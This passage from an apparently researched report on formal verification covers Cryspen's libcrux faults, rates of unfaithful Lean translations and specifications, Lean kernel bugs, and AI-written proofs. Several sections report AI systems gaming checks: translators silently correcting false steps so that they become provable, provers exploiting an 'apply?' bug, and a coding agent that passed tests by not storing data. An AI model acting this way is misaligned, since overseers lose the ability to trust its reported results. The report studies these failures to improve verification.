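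The findings are easy to check because most come with a file name and a line number. Cryspen corrected both faults in the ML-DSA signature checker in March and credited the discoverer. VulnCheck's third-party security advisory, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes*, lists several of the other faults as fixed and rates the group as high severity.

The paper groups the ways a fault can escape at the verification boundary into five types. Some boundary is inevitable because few projects could prove everything from the silicon up, as Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* points out in discussing the paper. Kobeissi found the same types of escape in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, so he does not regard them as unique to Cryspen. But he found that the two projects differed significantly in how they document their verification,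 whether they rerun proofs automatically when the code changes, and how clearly they communicate what the proofs cover.

The proofs for mlkem-native, an ML-KEM implementation that Amazon has imported into its library, have a clearly stated scope. For the C code, its developers claim proofs that it never misuses memory or does anything the C language leaves undefined. For the assembly code, they also claim proofs that it computes the right result. The correctness of the C code's results therefore depends on testing and review.

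*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how the verifiers of Microsoft's SymCrypt library also label the verified code in the source itself. They test their models of processor instructions against real processors, too. That test would have exposed Cryspen's multiplication fault almost at once, because multiplying nearly any two different numbers gives the wrong answer.

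The follow-up paper *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that the tool that translates Cryspen's programs for the prover can also leave gaps between a program and what the proof establishes about it.

### Signs of verification for show

Kobeissi's word "theatre" suggests a deliberate performance, but outsiders can rarely tell whether developers meant to mislead anyone. Verification for show is easier to define by its effect: people present a verification as strong evidence even though its success was nearly assured or the formal statement is far from the intended claim. Outsiders can look for four signs of it.

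| Sign | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated boundary | No list of what the proofs cover, or lists that disagree | Cryspen's status file and build settings gave different answers |
| Proofs not rerun | No public record of a full check of the current version | The build skipped slow proofs by default |
| Assumed lemmas | Important facts stated without proof or tests | Cryspen's assumptions about multiplication |
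| Claims wider than the statement | A slogan about the product where the theorem covers one part | A "formally verified" library with an unverified signature checker |

Skipped proofs are the most damaging fault. If a file is labeled "verified" whether or not anyone has run the proof, the label is as likely to appear on a false statement as on a true one. In the formula for a pass, t then equals f, so the label doesn't change the probability that the statement is true. Someone can detect this in an afternoon by downloading the code and running every proof with nothing skipped.

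An assumed lemma is less serious by itself, because every proof about a program has to assume something about the hardware. It becomes more serious if the developers fail to list or test their assumptions. Similarly, leaving the signature checker outside the verified boundary is a reasonable choice for a small team, provided that its customers know.

The fourth sign depends on who is making the claim. The researchers who proved the WPA2 handshake secure stated what they had proved, and it was true, but anyone who cited their theorem as proof that Wi-Fi was safe was making a broader claim. Cryspen's own headline was too broad. The page for its *Security Policy* calls libcrux "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", while the policy says that the software is still pre-release and has no supported versions. Symbolic Software found a more extreme case in Bertie, Cryspen's program for secure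 web connections, which had been the subject of verification research. Bertie's client accepted any certificate, even one made by an impostor, so it could not authenticate the server.

All four signs appeared somewhere in Cryspen's projects, alongside a large amount of real verification. The evidence is no more consistent with deliberate deception than with a small team publicly claiming more than it had yet proved. Bhargavan has said the company is revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

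### Did the verified parts fail less often?

The best evidence that the proofs prevented faults comes from CompCert, because Csmith tested verified and unverified compilers with the same kind of program. The absence of protocol faults in the three distributed systems is weaker evidence.

HACL* is an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped create, and Firefox and Linux both use code from it. About 135,000 lines of its C and assembly come from verified sources, and another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. Bhargavan reports that in nine years the developers twice found faults in their specifications, and that faults in the unverified lines were more common. Even three faults in the unverified lines would give that code more than a hundred times as many faults per line as the verified code. These counts are the developers' own recollections, and the unverified code handles differences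 between platforms, which cause trouble in any project.

Kobeissi's counts of nine faults outside the formal material and four inside it are a poor guide to failure rates, because they don't account for how much code was on each side. None of the four made the program's output incorrect. That evidence is stronger because Kobeissi was hostile and had every reason to find a verified routine that gave a wrong answer, which Cryspen had publicly invited him to do.

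Verified code does seem to fail less often, at least in the ways that its proofs rule out, but it is much less clear that the proofs were the best use of the effort. People tend to verify the parts they can describe most precisely, and they study those parts closely in the process, which would remove some faults even if they never finished the proof. Derek Jones (2017) raised a related objection to the distributed-systems study in a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. He argued that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, to find which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. None of these studies compared a team given a budget for proofs with a team given the same budget for testing, so they don't show which is the better use of resources.

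## How often a checked proof does not show what is claimed

A false pass is a verification that succeeds although the claim people take it to support is false. Nobody has measured how often this happens across all published proofs, but several audits and benchmarks have measured how often a formal statement, specification or model fails to match what it stands for. A mismatch doesn't always lead to a false pass, because the intended claim may be true anyway, or the formal statement may be false and so impossible to prove.

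### OpenAI's 722 papers

Buzzard's post on Xena gives four questions to ask before believing that a Lean repository proves a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code. The first two are whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The other two are which axioms the proof uses and whether a fault in the checker could have let an invalid proof through. Compiling the code can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

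The papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show why the statement should be checked first. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 of these cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a result that Buzzard considers impressive but that is not the conjecture.

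OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were unfinished. So in these 38 cases, only a reader who assumes that Lean code next to a paper proves its main theorem would be misled. The true number of mismatches could be higher, because nobody had systematically compared the other statements with their papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect problems. Three papers are no longer in OpenAI's release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

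### Can a proof vouch for its own statement?

Buzzard remarked that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. But a proof rules out only some errors in the statement. The theorem's list includes 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. Replacing one of them with a different group by mistake would leave the real one off the list and make the theorem unprovable. If an entry were too broad, however, the theorem would still be true, so a proof would not expose the mistake.

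A reader might start out 80% sure that the statement is faithful, with a 15% chance that a slip made it false and a 5% chance that a slip made it too weak. A proof rules out the 15%, which raises her confidence to 80/85, or 94%. If she thinks a weakened statement was twice as likely to get a proof as the faithful one, her confidence rises only to 89%. In either case, her remaining doubt is about whether the statement is too weak, and checking the proof again can't reduce it.

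Buzzard's inference is therefore sound, within limits. It is stronger than usual here because the agents had to work through the long published argument and repair it in places. A definition that made the whole theorem trivial would probably have led to a much shorter proof, but a single entry that was slightly too broad would not have. The inference is weakest when one system writes both the definitions and the proof and can change the definitions whenever the proof gets stuck.

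### Translating mathematics into Lean

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a Lean statement that compiles has the same meaning as its source. They had an AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful.

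Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority confirmed 54 as errors. An expert also checked 70 that both judges had accepted and found three errors. If that sample is typical, about 60 of the 198 compiling translations, or 30%, differed in meaning from the textbook.

One confirmed error is in the translation of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three reviewers gave this translation full marks. In another error, a condition about every loop in a region never refers to the loop, so it always holds. The translation therefore implies that any analytic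 function without zeros on a region has a logarithm there, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the origin.

Both translations are false, so neither could be proved. The 30% is therefore a rate of unfaithful statements, and the rate of false passes would be lower.

Giving the agent access to Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that the judges accepted from 45 to 127. It also raised the number that compiled but that the judges rejected, from 9 to 76. When the agent could see error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the translations it finished in one or two steps, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements presumably take more steps, so repeated editing may not explain the whole difference. But an agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily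 change what the statement means.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced compiling translations of 94% and 96% of the same statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections and found only four real errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes or involved defective or ambiguous textbook statements.

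Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula that applies to any imperfect judge. If a share e of the translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones (m and f both 10%), then 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. As translators improve, more of the rejections from a judge with fixed error rates are the judge's own mistakes.

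The four errors come to 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus partly graded its own work. Astra and Opus may also have seen the textbooks in training.

### Translating false claims

Only tests on incorrect mathematics show what translators do with mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as error-free and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false. Three AI judges agreed that about 98% of the alterations worked. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false Lean statement. If an automatic prover can prove the translation, the translator has silently corrected the mistake.

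The step with 3ˣ = 5, in which an empty condition let a wrong answer pass, comes from this benchmark. Kimina, a small model trained to write Lean, translated it. Kimina correctly made x a real number when translating the original step, which had the right answer, and made x a natural number only in the false version.

Four small models trained for translation all silently corrected many false steps. Among them, Goedel was the best at translating correct steps and the most likely to correct false ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are a side effect of training models to produce Lean that can be proved. When a simple program introduced cruder mistakes, for instance by changing the last number in a step, the share of false steps that became provable in Goedel's translations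 rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder sets of problems, perhaps because such mistakes are easier to notice and fix.

This design comes closer than the others to measuring false passes, because every altered claim is supposed to be false. It gives a lower bound, since the prover may fail to prove some statements that are true. It also can't detect every kind of unfaithfulness. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score.

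### Specifications for programs

Verus is a tool for proving that Rust programs meet their specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs, then ran it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions.

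The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models scored between 51% and 58%, often failing on problems for which they could write a correct program. Adding more tests steadily lowered the scores, so the true success rates are probably lower.

In one example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that requires only that the number appear at the returned position is too weak. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts the position of any of the three 20s, so a program that returned the wrong position could pass verification.

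In that study the agents wrote specifications without proofs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 cases in which an AI system had written a specification and Verus had accepted a proof that the program met it. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Wang and colleagues checked whether each specification was vacuous, tested it on examples, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

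The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong, since many failed only because Verus couldn't complete a proof of equivalence. About 24% of the accepted specifications had more definite evidence against them, usually a test case for which they gave the wrong result. Verus proved 104 of them vacuous. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed the comparison with it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

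A specification can also inherit a mistake from the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for incorrect programs. Most of the specifications that missed the fault did so because the code had misled the model into including the same mistake, while fewer were merely too weak. In these false passes, the proof succeeds although the program is wrong. They were much rarer than failed verifications, but testing the program against the same specification would also miss the error.

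### Models that follow the textbook

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can write faithful models of existing software in TLA+, the language Amazon's engineers use. The eleven pieces of software range from a simple lock in an operating system to large programs that keep several computers in agreement. The benchmark records what the software does when it runs, then checks whether the TLA+ model allows the same steps.

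Leading models now write nearly perfect TLA+ syntax, but according to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, they average only about 46% on conformance to the real system and 41% on invariants. When asked to model Etcd, a widely used database, Claude wrote a specification that reflected little of Etcd's own code and was very close to the one in the appendix of a well-known paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses.

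Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, another such system, had a similar fault. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and when a server receives a new vote from another server, it overwrites that server's old one. The model kept both, as many textbook examples do, so it could count votes that the real system would have discarded. A proof about that model would not show that ZooKeeper's actual election works correctly.

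The 46% is an average score, not the share of models that are faithful. A model that gets nine actions right and one wrong can score well and still make a proof worthless. The score also excludes any code that didn't run while the team was recording. It measures language models working alone, and agents that can read a repository and test their work do better. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent built by the benchmark's team, gets full scores on all the current tasks.

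### Errors in published collections

People have also published thousands of Lean statements as test problems for AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five popular collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine-checked certificate confirmed the defect, such as a statement with a counterexample or with conditions that nothing could meet.

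These counts are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several variants and many of the warnings point only to a possible hazard. Lean's arithmetic causes a lot of the warnings, because it gives an answer even where ordinary mathematics has none. In the natural numbers, subtracting 3 from 2 and dividing 2 by 0 both give 0. In another case, a problem was meant to say that N was the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But the condition did not exclude 0, which the problem's definition counted as a period of every sequence. Nothing could meet the condition, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

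Human review reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a repository, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The maintainers have still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements, or 3.8% of the current total. They found many of these when an AI system proved or disproved something that should have been much harder. This method is better at finding statements that are too easy or plainly false than unfaithful statements that are as hard as the real problem.

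### From unfaithful statements to false passes

| Sample | Judge | Share found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release | Buzzard's count | 13% omit the main theorem |
| 198 compiling translations by a GPT-5.2 agent | AI judges and people | about 30% |
| 432 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | AI judge, then AI review of its rejections | at least 1% |
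| 581 specifications by the best agent in Verus-SpecGym | Tests and hacks | at least 22% |
| 7,081 proved specifications by older models | Tests and proofs | about 24%, possibly far more |
| 7,559 reviewed statements in Formal Conjectures | Reviewers and provers | 3.8% corrected so far |

For AI systems released before mid-2026, probably between a fifth and a third of the statements that a proof tool accepted were unfaithful. For the newest models, the rate is probably a few percent or less when they state textbook mathematics using existing definitions. There is much less evidence about statements that depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, such as the one for the finite simple groups.

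The share of passes that are false depends on how often the claims are false. Suppose one claim in ten is false, and an AI system produces an accepted proof for 80% of the true ones. If it also mistranslates 30% of the false claims into statements it can prove, then 4% of all its passes are false. If it mistranslates only 3% of them this way, the figure drops to 0.4%. With perfect translation and a kernel that accepts one bad proof in a thousand, the figure would be about 0.01%. Improving the translation therefore helps much more than improving the kernel, until the translation is nearly perfect.

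### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. The official problem lists four alternatives, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle it. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, of C and D, in which the flow breaks down under a smooth outside force.

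Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with the written one and concluded that they do not correspond. If they are right, the Lean proof cannot serve as a certificate for the paper, and readers have to judge the written argument on its own merits. The Lean theorem would still follow from its axioms even if the written argument were entirely wrong, because Lean checks only the Lean proof.

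OpenAI is in a stronger position on whether the Lean theorem states the prize problem correctly. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the repository's statement of the problem and changed only details such as notation and imports. OpenAI would have found it hard to adjust a statement from someone else's public repository to suit its proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, but people and programs often show that a particular program stops. Similarly, the result rules out a translator that is always right but is little help in estimating how often a good one is wrong. Their examples of actual mistranslations are more useful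 for that, but they were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't provide a rate either.

A third complaint is about the official problem, not Lean. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". A proof of C or D doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force, so a Lean statement can match the official problem exactly and still leave that question open.

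### A fault in the kernel and another in its checker

The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 passed because of a bug in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. This is a rarer kind of false pass. The bug affected definitions of types that contain other structures built from the type itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary one, and parts of the original could be dropped before the kernel had checked them. An invalid expression in a dropped part was enough to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

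Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because the part of Lean that reads a user's code catches the invalid expression. The file bypassed that check by sending its definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should forbid such direct submissions. He argues that an attacker could also tamper with compiled files or memory, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions without help.

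The independent checker nanoda did inspect the place that Lean's kernel had missed. But the version used on the file had an unrelated fault. When a proof extracted one component from a structure, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type, so it accepted the hidden expression. The nanoda developers had fixed this fault a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar, who published the file, believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

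After the discovery, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them, which is good evidence that running one is worthwhile. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the design. A second checker protects against a mistake in the first only where different people worked out that step separately.

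Faults outside the kernel can also cause invalid proofs to be accepted. In versions of Lean before 4.20, the search command `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Systems trained to get proofs accepted can find such bugs even when no one instructs them to.

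### Cheap checks of a statement

A reader who can't follow a proof can still test its statement, and most of the tests take far less work than the proof did. One test is to prove consequences that should obviously hold. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so anyone who doubts Axiom's definition of that group can try to prove in Lean that the group it defines has 7,920 elements. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are supporting facts like this, and 2,144 of them are tests. If an AI prover refutes an easy special case that mathematicians settled long ago, the definition is probably wrong.

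Another test is to make the statement wrong on purpose and see whether Lean can refute it. If a calculation is still provable after 45 is changed to 51, the translation has lost part of its meaning. The same test works for programs. When auditors disabled IronFleet's duplicate check, the proof still went through.

It also helps to test a specification on particular inputs and outputs, including wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tried this by deliberately damaging specifications that they had proved equivalent to their references. Their test cases caught 334 of 415 specifications that had become too weak about outputs, and 391 of 394 that had become too strict about inputs. Some of the misses occurred because every invalid input also broke a condition that was still in the specification. In one task, for example, they deleted the condition that N be greater than 0, but the specification still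 rejected all the invalid inputs in their tests. Each invalid example should therefore break only one condition.

Checking for vacuity means looking for a case that meets all the conditions, or using a prover to try to derive a contradiction from them. Automatic tools can do this for thousands of statements at a time. They can also flag a variable that a condition introduces but never uses, which would have exposed the mistranslation about loops.

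Asking another AI model to compare the statement with its source is easier still, but not enough by itself. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, an AI judge missed 26% of the specifications that turned out to be faulty when run. A stronger method is to have two people or systems write the statement separately, then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and proved 113 equivalent. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, but a person should read those first.

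## Proofs of code written or checked by AI agents

An AI system that writes both a specification and its proof can adjust the specification until the proof succeeds. One protection is to start from a specification that people wrote earlier for another purpose. Many open-source projects have fuzz tests that are close to such a specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem turned these tests into theorems. The AI model Claude then proved the theorems for the compiled code of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

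### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, the entry point might try to decode the bytes as a picture. The fuzzer reports any run that crashes, misuses memory or fails an assertion, a condition that a programmer has written into the code. Nobody has to supply the correct outputs, because a correct program should never do any of these things.

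So the test already implies a general claim, although the fuzzer can check it only one input at a time. For a compiled entry point P, the corresponding theorem is roughly:

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when run on b

Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved statements about normal exit for 239 entry points. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

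The strength of each theorem depends on what the fuzz test asserts. If a test only decodes a picture, the theorem rules out crashes, but the decoder could still produce the wrong picture. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the theorem guarantees a match for every input.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. A report by the Russian news site OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a total of about 180 million lines, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. No person will ever read proofs of either length. The project took only a few weeks.

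### How doubtful were the libraries?

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults in these libraries that years of fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, a kind of fault that attackers often exploit. Before Claude found these faults, a developer might reasonably have been 99% sure, after so much fuzzing, that a given entry point never crashed.

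These faults allow a rough estimate of the prior probability that an entry point had no faults. If 200 faults were scattered at random over the 239 entry points, the average would be 0.84 per entry point, and each entry point would have about a 43% chance of having none. That is probably too low, because faults tend to cluster, some of these were logic errors that never cause a crash, and others may have been in entry points for which Claude never finished a proof. If the faults affected only a quarter of the entry points, the prior would be 75%.

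A perfect check yields 0.99 bits on average at the lower prior and 0.81 bits at the higher one, but would yield only 0.08 bits at the developer's 99%. The proofs were therefore about ten times as informative as someone who trusted the fuzzing would have expected. They were also far more informative than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture was about whether the conjecture is true.

Other searches suggest that widely used software has more faults than its users assume. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning important projects produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. People had reviewed only about 6,000, so nobody knows how many of the rest are real. The kernel, by contrast, can check 180 million lines of proof without waiting for human review.

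Most users of libexpat would have kept using it whether or not anyone finished a proof, so they have benefited mainly from the fix. A proof matters more to someone deciding whether to open files from strangers without isolating the library from the rest of the computer. If the harm from a break-in would be 50 times the benefit of skipping the isolation, she needs to be just over 98% sure the library is safe, and a prior of 75% is far too low. A theorem about the entry point raises her confidence that far only if she is also nearly certain that it applies to the program on her own machine.

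### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorems describe a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The program is static, so it contains all its library code instead of loading any when it starts. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. A compiler produces different machine code for each, and programmers often include separate routines for particular processors. One of Cryspen's faults was in one of these routines. The proofs don't cover the x86 version, but they should still raise confidence in it, since it comes from largely the same source code as the RISC-V version.

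A team at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 is working on this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the team believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover an entire run of a static 64-bit x86 Linux program. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. Like Anthropic and Theorem, the team verifies the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and the same method can cover programs from many compilers and languages.

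The theorems are also limited to the entry points. An application may call functions that the fuzz test never calls, or call the same functions in another order. EconoTimes notes that the result does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

Claude also changed some of the programs. An agent that may edit the code could make a no-crash theorem true by removing features, since a parser that rejects every file never crashes. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, but the theorem would hold either way, so someone has to review the changes and rerun the library's ordinary tests. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, where this concern doesn't arise. It is also publishing the specifications of targets that Claude couldn't prove, which lets outsiders see the failures too.

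OpenNET reports a stronger result for another program. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the format's public standard. A program that rejected all its input would not conform. The standard long predates the proof, so nobody could have tailored its requirements to suit the agent.

### Finding faults with a few prompts

Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. The SDK is a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes, which fixed bugs and race conditions. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two tasks run in a particular order, so proofs about single-threaded programs can't rule it out.

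Some people who replied to Cherny's post concluded that verification now took only a prompt. Others said nobody knew what such proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus partly agree with the critics. They accept that the bugs are real and that the method is very effective at finding them, but they don't think a run like this can yet show that the code is correct.

A mistake in the formal model does more damage when it hides a fault than when it raises a false alarm. If Claude misreads the code and reports a fault that isn't there, a developer may lose an hour trying to reproduce it. But if the misreading leads Claude to prove that a fault can't occur, there is nothing to reproduce, and nobody has a reason to look again. Quick formalization is therefore a good way to look for faults, but a poor basis for claiming that none are left.

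Agents can also find many faults without proving anything. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and comments, infers a property that should always hold, and tests it on generated inputs. For example, a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random values from the Wald distribution should return only positive numbers, but the agent found that it sometimes returned negative ones. The researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation, and NumPy's maintainers accepted their fix.

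Using Claude Opus 4.1, a much weaker model than today's, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular packages. The team reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They picked the 50 by hand, so these rates may not hold for the rest. When they had the model score all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

The negative Wald values are an example of a logic bug, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, and a proof that a program never crashes won't expose them either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A team that only wants to find logic bugs should probably start with those methods and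 save proofs for cases where it needs to know that none remain.

### A line-by-line copy of Python

CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, one line at a time. Python has no precise written definition, and its manual barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while CPython is searching the dictionary for that object.

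One short function works out how many numbers there are in a range. For a positive step, it calculates

1 + (end − 1 − start) / step

and rounds the division down. Counting from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. With extreme start and end points, the difference can be too large for C's ordinary integers, so the C code uses unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around past 2⁶⁴. The Lean copy wraps around in the same way. If the copy had used ordinary mathematical integers, a proof about it could have missed a fault that the wrapping caused. All the proofs about this function assume that the step is not zero, which the C code also asserts.

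The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything. An agent that did not write the copy must then approve the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had 18,898 theorems and lemmas. It covered about 16% of CPython. Coverage ranged from 9% of the standard library to 100% of the grammar rules.

The work led to 418 bug reports. Most describe minor bugs, but about 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. If each of these 55 concerned a different accepted function, about 1.4% of the functions would have had a serious fault. A proof that a given function has no such fault would then provide only about 0.1 bits of information on average.

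That is consistent with the much greater doubt about the fuzzed libraries, because an entry point runs many functions, and small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the whole. Proving a property of an entire program is therefore more informative than proving the same property of one typical function.

### Agents that write the program too

Anthropic and Theorem also had Claude write a new interpreter for part of Python in Rust. They used the tool Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The description could be wrong, so they also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest, about 850, were known edge cases.

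If none of the 1.7 million programs exposed an unknown disagreement, the rate of such disagreements is very likely below one in 500,000 for programs generated in the same way. That bound may not hold for programs that people write, which are different, or for those chosen by an attacker, who would look for the strangest ones. Still, the proof and the tests complement each other well, because the proof shows that the interpreter matches the description and the tests check the description against CPython.

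Other developers have agents write machine instructions directly. zkSecurity describes a project for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. When such a program has a bug, outsiders may see little except numbers that look meaningless, and it can be impossible to work out what went wrong. The project's agents therefore write RISC-V assembly code without a compiler and prove it correct in Lean.

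Another common design keeps the part that needs a proof small. An agent writes the pure calculations in the proof assistant's own language, proves them correct there, and translates them into ordinary code with a mechanical tool. The code that reads files or uses the network is not verified, so it needs thorough testing, as the faults found in libcrux and IronFleet show.

Proofs may also let agents speed up a program safely. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, an implementation of a common compression format. Its developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. An agent can rewrite the program to make it faster, and Lean will reject the new version if the theorem no longer holds.

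But the theorem guarantees only the properties it states. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also satisfies the round-trip property, and it runs very fast. If that property were the only constraint, an agent rewarded for speed might stop compressing altogether. Lorica describes a coding agent that similarly made a database six times faster without storing the data. That version passed every test because none of them checked whether the data was stored. A proof would have had the same gap if its specification had not required storage.

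### Why an agent may weaken the statement

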